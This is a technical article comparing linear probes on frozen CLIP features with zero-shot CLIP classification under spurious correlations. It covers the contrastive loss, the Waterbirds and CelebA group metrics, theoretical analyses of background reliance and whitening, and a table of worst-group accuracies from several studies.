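# Linear probes on frozen CLIP features and zero-shot CLIP under spurious correlations

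## Two ways to classify with a frozen CLIP encoder, and how reliance on background is measured

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pretraining) is a pair of neural networks, one for images and one for text, that OpenAI released in 2021. Each network turns its input into a vector, called an embedding, and training places an image's embedding near that of a matching caption. To classify images, people often keep the image network's weights fixed, which makes it a frozen encoder, and add a simple classifier on top. A zero-shot classifier uses a written description of each class, such as "a photo of a waterbird", and no training images. A linear probe learns one set of weights per class from labelled images.

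Both methods can go wrong by relying on context. Photographs of the same kind of object often share a setting, so a classifier can score well by recognizing the setting. *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) reports that in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, most butterfly pictures also contain flowers, and most pictures of tench, a freshwater fish, show someone holding the fish. A classifier that relies on the flowers or the person fails when they are absent. The evidence is mixed on whether a linear probe on CLIP relies on such cues less than a text prompt does, and the question is hard to settle partly because of what the usual metrics measure.

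### Contrastive pretraining

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, describes pretraining on 400 million image-caption pairs. Each training step takes a batch of $N$ pairs, encodes all the images and all the captions, and computes the similarity of every image to every caption. Of these $N^2$ similarities, $N$ belong to true pairs. Write $I_j$ and $T_j$ for the image and caption embeddings of pair $j$, scaled to length one. The loss is then

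$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{I_j\cdot T_j/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{I_j\cdot T_k/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{I_j\cdot T_j/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{I_k\cdot T_j/\tau}}\right].$$

The first term is small when an image is closer to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch, and the second is small when a caption is closer to its own image than to the other images. The temperature $\tau$ is a positive number that training adjusts along with the networks. A smaller $\tau$ increases the effect of a given difference in similarity.

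This loss does not favor the object over the rest of the picture. If captions with the word "albatross" usually accompany pictures of open sea, an encoder that represents the sea will match pictures to captions better than one that doesn't. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) describes this as a general property of such models, whose training exploits whatever occurs together in web data. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning* (Yang, Nushi and colleagues, 2023) reports an example in which a pretrained CLIP model recognized baby pacifiers less accurately when there was no baby in the picture.

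### Two sets of weights for one embedding

Let $u$ be the embedding of an image $x$, and $\hat u = u/\lVert u\rVert$ the same vector scaled to length one. For the zero-shot classifier, the text encoder embeds one prompt per class, and scaling to length one gives a vector $\hat w_c$ for each class $c$. The probability of class $c$ is

$$p_{\text{zero-shot}}(c\mid x)=\frac{\exp(\hat w_c\cdot\hat u/\tau)}{\sum_{c'}\exp(\hat w_{c'}\cdot\hat u/\tau)}.$$

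The product $\hat w_c\cdot\hat u$ is the cosine of the angle between prompt and image. Zhang and Ré (2022), in *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness*, set this formula beside that of the linear probe, which in the same notation is

$$p_{\text{probe}}(c\mid x)=\frac{\exp(w_c\cdot u+b_c)}{\sum_{c'}\exp(w_{c'}\cdot u+b_{c'})}.$$

Here the $w_c$ come from labelled images. The constants $b_c$ are optional, and Zhang and Ré leave them out. Ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimization or ERM, picks the weights that minimize the average loss over the $n$ training images:

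$$\hat W=\arg\min_{W}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}-\log p_{\text{probe}}(y_i\mid x_i),$$

where $y_i$ is the correct class of image $i$. With two classes and an embedding of 1,024 numbers, that means fitting 2,048 weights, plus the constants if there are any.

A single zero-shot prediction shows what the temperature does. CLIP's default at test time is $\tau=0.01$, which amounts to multiplying each cosine by 100. Suppose an image has a cosine of 0.27 with the waterbird prompt and 0.25 with the landbird prompt. The scaled scores are 27 and 25, and the probability of "waterbird" is

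$$\frac{e^{27}}{e^{27}+e^{25}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2}}\approx 0.88.$$

Without the scaling, the probability of "waterbird" would be 0.505, barely above chance. If the same bird appeared in front of a forest, the cosines might become 0.26 and 0.27. The difference in scores would then be −1, the probability of "waterbird" would fall to about 0.27, and the prediction would flip. These cosines are invented, but they show how a small movement of the embedding can change the predicted class.

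*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* describes the zero-shot classifier as a logistic regression with normalized inputs, normalized weights, a temperature and no constant term. Normalizing the image vector and applying the temperature each divide all of an image's scores by the same positive number, which changes the prediction's confidence but not the top-scoring class. A linear probe with $w_c=\hat w_c$ and $b_c=0$ therefore gives the same answers as the zero-shot classifier on every image. If a trained probe relies more on background than the zero-shot classifier does, the reason is the weights that training selected, since a linear probe can also represent the zero-shot classifier's decisions.

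Linear probes and zero-shot classification do not always use the same embedding. For vision transformers, one of CLIP's two families of image encoder, the original CLIP paper trained its probes on features taken just before the final linear map into the space shared by images and text. A probe trained there can use directions that the map discards, which zero-shot classification cannot use. Zhang and Ré trained their probes on the final embedding, which makes the comparison between the two methods cleaner.

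With two classes, the decision depends only on the difference between the two weight vectors. If changing the background from forest to lake moves the embedding by $\delta$, the probe's score difference changes by $(w_1-w_2)\cdot\delta$. This product measures a linear classifier's reliance on background. It can be zero even when $\delta$ is large, so an encoder may encode the background in detail while the classifier does not use it.

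### Groups

To see reliance on background from outside, researchers sort test images by more than their class. The convention comes from Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. Each image has a class $y$ and also an attribute $a$, such as the type of background, that goes with the class in the training data without defining it. This is the spurious attribute. Every combination of $a$ and $y$ forms a group, so two classes and two backgrounds make four groups. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on whichever group the classifier handles worst,

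$$\text{WGA}=\min_{g}\ \text{acc}_g,$$

and the robustness gap is the average accuracy minus this number, in percentage points. Both require group labels, annotations that give the attribute of each test image as well as its class.

The benchmark that papers use most for backgrounds is Waterbirds, which Sagawa and colleagues assembled by cutting and pasting. They took bird photographs from a collection called CUB, which comes with an outline of each bird, cut the birds out, and placed them on scenes from a second collection, Places. Seabirds and waterfowl, from albatrosses to mallards, count as waterbirds and all other species as landbirds. The water scenes are oceans and natural lakes; the land scenes are bamboo and broadleaf forests. In the training set 95% of the birds of each class stand on the matching background. In the validation and test sets, each class splits evenly between land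 and water. *ExMap* (2024), a later paper on robustness without group labels, lists the counts, to which the last column here adds the score of a classifier that ignores the bird and answers "waterbird" whenever it detects water:

| Group | Training images | Test images | Accuracy of a background-only classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 2,255 | 100% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 2,255 | 0% |
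| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 642 | 0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 642 | 100% |

Landbirds on water and waterbirds on land are the minority groups. Together they supply 240 of the 4,795 training images, and since ordinary training gives every image the same weight, they account for 5% of the average that it minimizes. (Group-balanced probes, a later subject, change those weights.)

The test set is split evenly so that each group's accuracy can be measured precisely. If a classifier gets about half of a group right, the standard error of its measured accuracy is about 7 percentage points with 56 images and 2 points with 642. Sagawa and colleagues could split the test set evenly only because they made the images themselves.

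CelebA, the other standard benchmark, contains real photographs of celebrities. The task is to tell blond hair from other hair, and the spurious attribute is gender as the dataset annotates it. Of the 162,770 training images, only 1,387 show blond men, while 22,880 show blond women. Rudner, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the GAP*, give the shares as 44% non-blond women, 14% blond women, 41% non-blond men and 1% blond men.

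Gender predicts hair colour in CelebA much less well than background predicts bird type in Waterbirds. About 94% of the blond people in CelebA are women, much as 95% of the waterbirds are on water, but people without blond hair divide almost evenly between women and men, and most women are not blond. The best guess from gender alone is therefore always "not blond", which is right for 85% of the training images and wrong for every blond person. Gender can tip doubtful cases, whereas the background in Waterbirds nearly determines the label. CelebA's correlation also doesn't involve background, so the dataset bears on context cues only by analogy, and a result about blond men may not carry over to birds.

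### What the averages hide

The background-only classifier gets 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 training images right, or 95.0%, but its worst-group accuracy is 0%. A second classifier that ignored the background and got 85% of every group right would score ten points lower on the training images, even though it is clearly better at recognizing birds.

On the evenly split test set the background-only classifier scores 50.0%, since it is right about half of each class. Many papers would still report 95.0%. Because the test set does not have the proportions of the training set, Sagawa and colleagues compute an adjusted average, and others have followed them; *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift* (2022) spells out the steps. First measure the accuracy on each group of test images. Then average the four figures, weighting each by its group's share of the training set:

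$$\text{adjusted average}=\frac{3498\cdot 100\%+184\cdot 0\%+56\cdot 0\%+1057\cdot 100\%}{4795}=95.0\%.$$

The adjusted average estimates a classifier's accuracy on new images drawn in the same group proportions as the training set. This estimate is useful, but it makes the robustness gap depend on which average is used. The background-only classifier has a gap of 95 points under the adjusted average and 50 under the plain one, even though its predictions are the same. Worst-group accuracy does not depend on the choice of average, so it is safer to compare across papers.

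Low worst-group accuracy, even alongside a high average, does not prove that a classifier relies on the background. A classifier that calls every bird a landbird ignores the background, yet its worst-group accuracy is also 0%. Its adjusted average is 76.8%, because landbirds are that common in the training set. A probe can learn this class imbalance from its training images, particularly through its constants $b_c$, while a zero-shot classifier has no access to the class frequencies. So when a probe does badly on waterbirds on land, its accuracy on waterbirds on water should be checked too. If both are low, the problem is with the class. If only the first is low, the background is the likely cause. Yang and colleagues use a similar measure in their search for spurious attributes. They subtract accuracy on images without the attribute from accuracy on images with it, class by class for ImageNet.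 The same check matters even more on CelebA, where the rarest group also belongs to the rarer class.

The figures have to come from images the classifier was not trained on. Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned an entire network on Waterbirds until it classified every training image correctly, including those in minority groups, but it classified only 60.0% of the test images in its worst group correctly.

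Some of the choices behind a comparison use group labels in ways that are easy to miss. Zhang and Ré trained their probes in the ordinary way, but they used worst-group accuracy on validation images to choose the training settings, the stopping point and the zero-shot prompt template. Both classifiers therefore relied partly on group labels. Sagawa and colleagues caution that the Waterbirds validation set is also unusually helpful, because a validation set split off from skewed data would normally be skewed too.

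The wording of the prompts can also favour one side. Sarridis and colleagues test models on UrbanCars, a benchmark that shows city and country cars against city and country scenes. Their prompts name car types such as "sedan" and "pickup" to avoid mentioning the scene. Waterbirds has the same problem, because the word "waterbird" names the spurious background along with the bird. Some of a zero-shot classifier's reliance on water in this benchmark may therefore come from the class names.

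### Two sources of correlation

The zero-shot classifier and the probe use the same frozen encoder, so both have access to whatever it encodes about backgrounds. The zero-shot classifier's weights are derived from text and carry associations from the pretraining captions. Sarridis and colleagues point out that zero-shot use has no task-specific stage for correcting these associations. A probe discards the text-derived weights, including any association between the word "waterbird" and water, and fits new ones to its own training set. If that set is Waterbirds, where bird type matches background in 95% of training images, the probe may learn an even stronger association between waterbirds and water. Yang and colleagues warn that adapted models in general can reproduce correlations from the new domain or its training data.

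The two sources can contain different correlations. Yang and colleagues report that CLIP had not learned the link between gender and hair colour that supervised models are known to learn from CelebA. If that is right, a probe trained in the ordinary way on CelebA could learn a spurious correlation that zero-shot CLIP lacks. If web captions instead tie a class closely to one setting, and the probe's training images show it in many, one would expect the probe to rely less on the setting than zero-shot CLIP does. The evidence therefore has to show, for a given encoder and training set, which classifier's answers change more when the background changes and the object stays the same.

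## What theory predicts for each classifier

Theorists have mostly studied the two classifiers separately because their weights come from different data. Two analyses of caption training start from almost the same data and reach opposite conclusions about zero-shot classification. Theory about the probe is largely about which features it can use with the smallest weights when training penalizes large ones.

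### Captions that name the bird or the background

Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting is a Double-Edged Sword*, analyze a miniature version of contrastive pretraining. Each image has a label $y$, equal to +1 or −1 with even odds, and a spurious attribute $c$ that equals $y$ with probability $p$. In Waterbirds terms, $y$ is the kind of bird and $c$ the background. The image has three parts:

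$$x_r\sim N(y,\sigma_r^2),\qquad x_c=c,\qquad x_n\sim N(0,\sigma_n^2 I).$$

The robust feature $x_r$ is a noisy reading of the bird, $x_c$ is an exact reading of the background, and $x_n$ is noise unrelated to either. Only four captions exist, all equally common: "waterbird", "landbird", "water" and "land". The caption "waterbird" comes with a random image that has $y=+1$, and "water" with a random image that has $c=+1$. The image encoder $\phi$ and the text encoder $\omega$ are linear, and training minimizes

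$$-2\,\mathbb E_{(x,t)}\big[\phi(x)\cdot\omega(t)\big]+\mathbb E_x\mathbb E_t\big[(\phi(x)\cdot\omega(t))^2\big].$$

The first average is over matching image-caption pairs, and the second is over images and captions picked independently. This loss differs from CLIP's own, but one can write down its solution for unlimited data.

To see what the text encoder learns, count how often two captions fit the same image. An image that fits "waterbird" also fits "water" with probability $p$ and "land" with probability $1-p$, and it never fits "landbird". With the captions in the order waterbird, landbird, water, land, this gives

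$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0&p&1-p\\0&1&1-p&p\\p&1-p&1&0\\1-p&p&0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

A text encoder with $k$ output numbers keeps the $k$ eigenvectors of this matrix with the largest eigenvalues. The vector $(1,1,1,1)$ has eigenvalue $2$, $(1,-1,1,-1)$ has $2p$, and $(1,-1,-1,1)$, which would distinguish "waterbird" from "water", has $2(1-p)$. Setlur and colleagues state their result (Theorem 4.2) for $k=2$, so the encoder drops the third vector whenever $p$ exceeds one half. "Waterbird" and "water" then both get the embedding $(1,1)$, and "landbird" and "land" both get $(1,-1)$.

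The image encoder increases the reliance on the background. Images that share a caption cluster more tightly along the clean background feature than along the noisy bird feature, so weighting the background more heavily lowers the loss. For $p=0.95$ and $\sigma_r=1$, the matrices in the paper's appendix give a zero-shot score of about $0.41\,x_r+0.82\,x_c$. A waterbird on land has $x_c=-1$, so the classifier gets it right only if $x_r$ exceeds 2.0. This happens 16% of the time, since $x_r$ has mean 1 and standard deviation 1.

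In the general case, the label classifier has worst-group error $\tfrac12\operatorname{erfc}(-c_1\sigma_r)$ for some positive constant $c_1$ (Theorem 4.1). Because erfc is greater than 1 for negative arguments, this error is above one half, which is worse than guessing. A classifier built from the prompts "water" and "land" has worst-group error $\tfrac12\operatorname{erfc}(c_2\sigma_r)$, which shrinks as the bird feature gets noisier.

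The result rests on strong assumptions:

- Both encoders are linear.
- The embedding has two dimensions, where CLIP's has hundreds or more. A third would keep the pattern that separates "waterbird" from "water".
- The pretraining images carry the same correlation as the downstream task, to the same degree.

If the class prompts and the background prompts had identical embeddings, the class and background classifiers would always give the same answer. Exactly one of them would be right on each image of a waterbird on land, so their accuracies on that group would add up to 100%. Setlur and colleagues measured worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds of about 59% for the label and 91% for the background, which is impossible with identical embeddings. Real CLIP has the weakness that the theorem describes, but in a much milder form.

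### Captions that describe the bird

Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift*, start from nearly the same two features and conclude that zero-shot classification is robust. Their captions record everything in the image, including what the particular bird looks like. For linear encoders and a simplified contrastive loss, they show that the similarity of an image and a text is roughly a sum of products of their features, weighted by how those features vary together in the training pairs. Their class prompt describes the average bird of the class and contains no background at all. The zero-shot score is then proportional to

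$$(1+\sigma_r^2)\,x_r+(2p-1)\,x_c.$$

Here, noise in the bird feature raises its weight. The loss rewards matching each image to its own caption rather than to those of other images in the same class, and only features that vary within the class help with that. Xue and colleagues call this intra-class contrasting. With $p=0.95$ and $\sigma_r=1$, the score is $2x_r+0.9x_c$, so the classifier gets a waterbird on land right whenever $x_r>0.45$, which happens 71% of the time. In this model, its accuracy on such images cannot fall below chance.

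The result depends heavily on the captions. If they name the class but don't describe how the individual animal looks, the weight on $x_r$ drops from 2 to 1 and the accuracy from 71% to 54%. Xue and colleagues tested this with handwritten digits on colored backgrounds, where 99.5% of the digits from 0 to 4 had one background color and 99.5% of the digits from 5 to 9 had the other. On randomly colored digits, contrastive training beat supervised training when the simulated captions specified the variant of the digit. Also specifying the shade of the background made little difference.

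They also describe a second mechanism, in which captions for one class correct an association in another. If most pictures labelled "tree" show green leaves, but captions of wolves and ski resorts mention bare trees, the model can learn that trees need not be green. With a spurious feature ten times as strong as the core feature, and incidental features at a third of full strength, their condition for guaranteeing perfect accuracy works out to more than 3,584 classes.

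The two analyses disagree because they make different assumptions about captions and prompts. Setlur and colleagues assume that a caption names one thing, and their class prompt becomes associated with the background of the image-caption pairs it appeared in. Xue and colleagues assume that captions describe the bird and that the prompt carries no information about the background. The second assumption is hard to accept when the prompt is the word "waterbird". CLIP's web captions presumably include both kinds, so CLIP should fall somewhere between the two predictions.

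Xue and colleagues also write that using zero-shot classification rather than a trained linear classifier is crucial for robustness. This claim has weaker support, because their theorem about supervised training assumes that inputs have at least about as many dimensions as there are training examples, and a frozen CLIP embedding usually has far fewer.

### A probe with unlimited labelled images

The same toy data can show what a probe would do. Give the probe $x_r$ and $x_c$, unlimited training images and no penalty on its weights. Logistic regression then converges to the true log-odds of the label,

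$$\log\frac{P(y=+1\mid x_r,x_c)}{P(y=-1\mid x_r,x_c)}=\frac{2}{\sigma_r^2}\,x_r+\log\!\Big(\frac{p}{1-p}\Big)\,x_c.$$

With $p=0.95$, the coefficient on the background is 2.94 no matter how clear the bird is. The coefficient on the bird is 8 when $\sigma_r=0.5$ and 0.5 when $\sigma_r=2$. The table gives the resulting accuracy on waterbirds on land, next to the two zero-shot scores.

| Noise in the bird feature ($\sigma_r$) | Bird feature alone | Probe | Zero-shot, captions that name one thing | Zero-shot, captions that describe the bird |
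|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98% | 90% | 31% | 71% |
| 1 | 84% | 32% | 16% | 71% |
| 2 | 69% | 1% | 2% | 66% |

The theory predicts no fixed ranking of the classifiers. The probe beats both versions of zero-shot classification when the embedding shows the bird clearly. When the bird is hard to make out, the probe relies almost completely on the background, because at $\sigma_r=1$ using the background raises average accuracy on data like the training set from 84% to 96%. No amount of extra data with the same correlation would change this reliance.

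The calculation assumes that a probe can recover $x_r$ and $x_c$ from the embedding. This holds in the two-dimensional solution above because the two image features are different mixtures of $x_r$ and $x_c$. However, Setlur and colleagues describe the features as almost fully coupled, a tension that becomes clearer with the balanced probes discussed later.

### Why directions of large variance cost less

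Real probes train on limited data, usually with a penalty on the weights, and this adds a second reason to use the background. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, explain it with the max-margin classifier. Write the label of image $i$ as $y_i=\pm1$, its centered embedding as $u_i$, and the difference between the two classes' weight vectors as $w$. The margin $y_i\,w\cdot u_i$ is positive when the classifier is right. The max-margin classifier is the smallest $w$ that gives every training image a margin of at least 1:

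$$\min_w \lVert w\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\,w\cdot u_i\ge 1\ \text{ for all } i.$$

The maximum-margin classifier exists only if some linear classifier gets all the training labels right. In that case, the direction of the logistic regression weights gradually approaches that of the maximum-margin classifier during gradient descent without a penalty. The same happens with an L2 penalty (on the sum of squared weights) as the penalty shrinks to zero.

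Now describe the embeddings by their principal directions, the uncorrelated axes along which they vary. Let $\lambda_k$ be the variance along direction $k$ and $w_k$ the classifier's weight on it. Define $v_k=\sqrt{\lambda_k}\,w_k$. The score is then

$$w\cdot u=\sum_k w_k u_k=\sum_k v_k\,\frac{u_k}{\sqrt{\lambda_k}}.$$

Each $u_k/\sqrt{\lambda_k}$ has variance 1, so $v_k$ measures how strongly direction $k$ moves the score. Since $w_k=v_k/\sqrt{\lambda_k}$, the quantity that training keeps small is

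$$\lVert w\rVert^2=\sum_k\frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k}.$$

A feature direction with larger variance needs a smaller weight to have the same influence on the score. With a fixed L2 penalty of strength $\alpha$, training minimizes the average loss plus $\alpha\sum_k v_k^2/\lambda_k$, where $v_k$ is the influence of direction $k$ on the score and $\lambda_k$ is the variance along it. The same influence therefore adds a smaller penalty when the variance is larger. This does not affect the zero-shot classifier, because its weights come from the text encoder and do not depend on the variances of the task's images.

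Suppose the core feature is ±1 and the background is ±3. A margin of 1 requires a weight of 1 if the classifier uses only the core feature, and a weight of 1/3 if it uses only the background. The squared weights are $1^2=1$ and $(1/3)^2=1/9$, and this ninefold difference comes entirely from the background's larger scale.

But a classifier that uses only the background gives a waterbird on land a margin of −1. To fit that image, training has to memorize it by putting weight on its random peculiarities. Let the noise part of each embedding have squared length $s^2$, and let the noise vectors of different images be orthogonal, so that memorizing one image doesn't affect the others. Lifting a margin from −1 to 1 then costs $4/s^2$. With $m$ minority images, the two pure solutions cost

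$$\text{core only: }1,\qquad\qquad \text{background plus memorization: }\frac19+\frac{4m}{s^2}.$$

For the 240 minority images of Waterbirds, the background solution is cheaper if $s^2$ is above 1,080. At $s^2=5{,}000$ it costs 0.30.

Training can also mix these two solutions. If the background supplies a share $b$ of the majority's margin and the core feature supplies the rest, the objective is $(1-b)^2+Kb^2$, where $K$ is its value for the pure background solution. The minimum is at $b=1/(1+K)$. For $K=0.30$, the background supplies 77% of the margin, and the objective is 0.23, lower than for either pure solution. A new waterbird on land gets a margin of $1-2b$ before noise, which is negative exactly when $K<1$. In this example, the classifier therefore starts to fail on the minority when the pure background solution's objective falls below that of the pure core solution.

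The memorization argument comes from Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*. In their setup the core feature is noisy, so a classifier that uses only that feature has to memorize a fixed fraction of the training set, while one that uses the background memorizes only the minority. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, express this comparison as a ratio that could be measured on real embeddings. They divide the size of the weights needed to fit the minority images alone by the size needed to fit all the images. The max-margin classifier must have a large spurious component when this ratio is close to 0 and a small one when it is close to 1.

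### How far memorization applies to CLIP

The proof by Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues requires far more noise dimensions than training examples. Waterbirds has 4,795 training images, so their noise vectors can't all be orthogonal in a 1,024-dimensional CLIP embedding. Weights that memorize one rare image therefore also shift the scores of other images. This limits how far the proof applies to Waterbirds, and limits it much more for a dataset the size of CelebA.

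Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, prove that a max-margin classifier can still depend more on the background than on a perfectly clean core feature, even with fewer dimensions than examples. Their data match the worked example, with a core feature of ±1 and a shortcut of ±$B$. The theorem requires a large enough $B$, a minority of $k$ examples that makes up less than a tenth of the $n$ training examples, and a dimension $d\ge C_1k\log(3n)$. For Waterbirds, $k\log(3n)$ is about 2,300 and the dimension is 1,024. The proof doesn't specify the constant $C_1$, so we can't tell whether the theorem applies to Waterbirds.

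An experiment in the same paper used similar proportions. With 300 dimensions and $B=10$, a linear model fitted all 1,000 training examples, about 100 of which were exceptions. On new data, it correctly classified roughly 90% of the examples that followed the shortcut and roughly 30% of the exceptions. However, the experiment does not isolate the effect of the margin. A feature ten times as large also gets larger gradients, so the model learns it first, and gradient descent approaches the max-margin solution slowly.

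The choice of loss also matters. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, study linear regression with squared error and more examples than dimensions. They measure reliance on the background by replacing the object in an image with an unrelated one, keeping the background, and measuring how much the output still varies with the original label. Without a penalty, the expected reliance is zero, because the fitted weights equal the true ones, which are zero on the background, plus an error from label noise that averages out. As the penalty grows, reliance rises to a peak and later falls. It falls because all outputs shrink toward zero, which would not by itself correct a classifier's decisions. Bombari and Mondelli also prove that, given enough data, the penalty with the lowest error on data like the training set lies in the range where reliance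 is still rising. A researcher who tunes a probe on skewed validation data should therefore expect some reliance on the background.

This differs from the result for the max-margin classifier, which uses the background even as the penalty goes to zero, because the two losses treat margins differently. Logistic loss allows large margins on the majority and small ones on the minority, while squared error pulls every margin toward the same value. Puli and colleagues show that in their data, with fewer dimensions than examples, a classifier with equal margins on all training examples must use the core feature alone. Both results assume that the core feature determines the label, apart from label noise. If the embedding encodes the bird only weakly, the background gives the probe more information about the label, so the probe has a reason to use it under either loss.

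### Whitening

If the problem is that the penalty is smaller along some directions than others, one remedy is to whiten the embeddings. Whitening centers them, removes the correlations between coordinates and rescales every direction to variance 1. Every $\lambda_k$ becomes 1 and the penalty becomes $\sum_k v_k^2$. Holstege and colleagues note that, up to a constant factor, this sum equals the average squared margin on the training images. A classifier that gives every image a margin of exactly 1 therefore can't be improved on, and a clean core feature provides one.

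After whitening, a feature no longer gets more weight for having a larger scale, but it still gets more weight for being more informative about the label. Holstege and colleagues derive the limiting weights of a whitened max-margin classifier when there are more noise dimensions than examples. If the background matches the label 90% of the time and both features have noise of variance 0.01 on their original scale, their formula gives contributions to the score of about 0.97 from the core feature and about 0.02 from the background. If both noise variances are 1, the contributions are 0.40 and 0.24.

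Their main test fitted L2-penalized probes to the final features of a ResNet-50, an image network pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on each image benchmark. Over ten runs on Waterbirds, whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 percentage points compared with no preprocessing. It also helped on CelebA. A common default is to rescale each coordinate to unit variance without removing correlations. On Waterbirds, this did 23.6 points worse than whitening, or about 10 points worse than no preprocessing.

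On MultiNLI, a language benchmark in which negation words often appear in contradictions, whitening moved the probe to directions of smaller variance but did not significantly change its worst-group accuracy. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation may not be a large-variance feature, and that the task may sometimes need it.

None of the encoders was CLIP. A second set of image experiments used DINO, a vision transformer pretrained without labels or captions, and gave similar results when comparing whitening with no preprocessing. Holstege and colleagues fine-tuned that network on the benchmarks too. Fine-tuning on Waterbirds could increase the variance along directions that encode background, so the gain from whitening might be smaller on a frozen CLIP encoder. The gain depends on how much of CLIP's variance on these images comes from the background.

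### Predictions to test

If Setlur and colleagues are right about zero-shot CLIP, prompts that name the background should work well on the images where class prompts fail. More pretraining data with the same correlations should not help, since their result assumes unlimited data. Sarridis and colleagues designed their study to test this kind of claim, varying model scale, training data, architecture and input representation. Their tasks include some with two spurious attributes, such as the scene and a nearby object in UrbanCars, where a zero-shot classifier must not rely on either. If Xue and colleagues are right, encoders trained on more descriptive captions should rely less on background, and accuracy on minority groups should stay above chance.

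A probe should respond to changes that do not affect the zero-shot classifier. With the encoder fixed, weakening the correlation in the labelled images from 95% toward 50% should shrink the probe's weight on the background toward zero. Whitening should help where background directions have large variance, and a stronger penalty should hurt, at least at first. Squared error should lead to less reliance on the background than logistic loss when the embedding shows the class clearly.

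The linear probe should outperform zero-shot CLIP when the class is easy to read from the embedding and CLIP's pretraining captions tied the class closely to one setting. It should do worse when the class is hard to read from the embedding and the probe's training images of that class almost always show the same background.

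## Direct comparisons on benchmarks with known groups

In experiments, as in the theory, neither classifier is always better. A probe trained in the ordinary way usually has higher worst-group accuracy than zero-shot CLIP on Waterbirds, but lower on CelebA. Results also vary widely between studies. Two studies that trained probes on a CLIP ResNet reported worst-group accuracies of 7.9% and 61.4% on Waterbirds.

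### The paired results

Six studies ran both a linear probe and zero-shot classification on the same encoder. Zhang and Ré, Yang and colleagues, and Setlur and colleagues used them as baselines for their own methods. *Refining Skewed Perceptions in Vision-Language Models through Visual Representations* (Dai and Joshi, 2024) trained probes with a single pass through the Waterbirds training set. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) added two datasets and three encoders. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Zaazou and Thomas, 2026) varied the strength of the correlation in the training set and also tested SigLIP 2, a newer image-text model whose training loss is computed separately for each image-caption pair.

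The table below covers five datasets besides Waterbirds and CelebA. In MetaShift the task is to tell cats from dogs, and the training photographs mostly show cats indoors and dogs outdoors. BAR has six actions, each paired in training with one kind of place, such as diving with underwater scenes, and its test images show the actions in other places. Zhu and colleagues moved 5% of the BAR test images into the training set to add some exceptions to these pairings. For their gender task, Zaazou and Thomas took people from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and placed women in kitchens and men on construction sites.

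Living-17 groups images by kind of animal within a broader class, such as gibbons and gorillas among apes. CIFAR-10.02 merges two collections of small photographs of the same ten classes and groups images by the collection they came from. Neither benchmark bases its groups on a spurious attribute.

ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 are convolutional networks. ViT-B and ViT-L are smaller and larger vision transformers, and the number after the slash in their names is the width in pixels of the patches they divide an image into.

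| Dataset | Study | Encoder | Zero-shot | Probe | Design notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, 95% correlation | Zhang and Ré | ResNet-50 | 36.6 | 7.9 | Prompt template and stopping point chosen on validation worst-group accuracy |
| | Zhang and Ré | ViT-L/14 | 25.7 | 65.9 | Same |
| | Yang and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 44.9 | 54.4 | Tuned CLIP's projection layers; stopped on validation worst-group accuracy |
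| | Yang and colleagues | ViT-L/14, 336-pixel images | 34.0 | 58.1 | Same |
| | Dai and Joshi | ResNet | 36.1 | 61.4 | One pass through the training set |
| | Dai and Joshi | ViT | 35.7 | 72.3 | Same |
| | Setlur and colleagues | ViT-L/14 | 59.4 | 70.7 | Possibly not OpenAI's weights |
| | Zhu and colleagues | ResNet-101 | 33.6 | 62.9 | Zero-shot figure matches Zhang and Ré's |
| | Zhu and colleagues | ViT-B/32 | 47.0 | 56.8 | Same |
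| | Zhu and colleagues | ViT-B/16 | 34.0 | 66.5 | Same |
| | Zaazou and Thomas | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 51.3 | 61.6 | Weights trained on LAION, an open dataset; mean of five runs |
| | Zaazou and Thomas | SigLIP 2 ViT-B/16 | 50.9 | 67.4 | Mean of five runs |
| Waterbirds, 100% correlation | Zaazou and Thomas | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 51.3 | 24.5 | No minority images in training |
| | Zaazou and Thomas | SigLIP 2 ViT-B/16 | 50.9 | 21.9 | Same |
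| CelebA | Zhang and Ré | ResNet-50 | 74.0 | 11.9 | Hair colour |
| | Zhang and Ré | ViT-L/14 | 62.1 | 28.3 | Hair colour |
| | Setlur and colleagues | ViT-L/14 | 77.7 | 54.8 | Almost certainly hair colour |
| MetaShift | Zhu and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 86.2 | 75.4 | Probe chosen on validation worst-group accuracy |
| | Zhu and colleagues | ViT-L/14 | 93.2 | 84.6 | Same |
| BAR | Zhu and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 74.4 | 54.9 | No validation set; probe from the last pass |
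| | Zhu and colleagues | ViT-L/14 | 81.7 | 89.0 | Same |
| COCO gender, 95% correlation | Zaazou and Thomas | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 48.3 | 23.4 | Mean of five runs |
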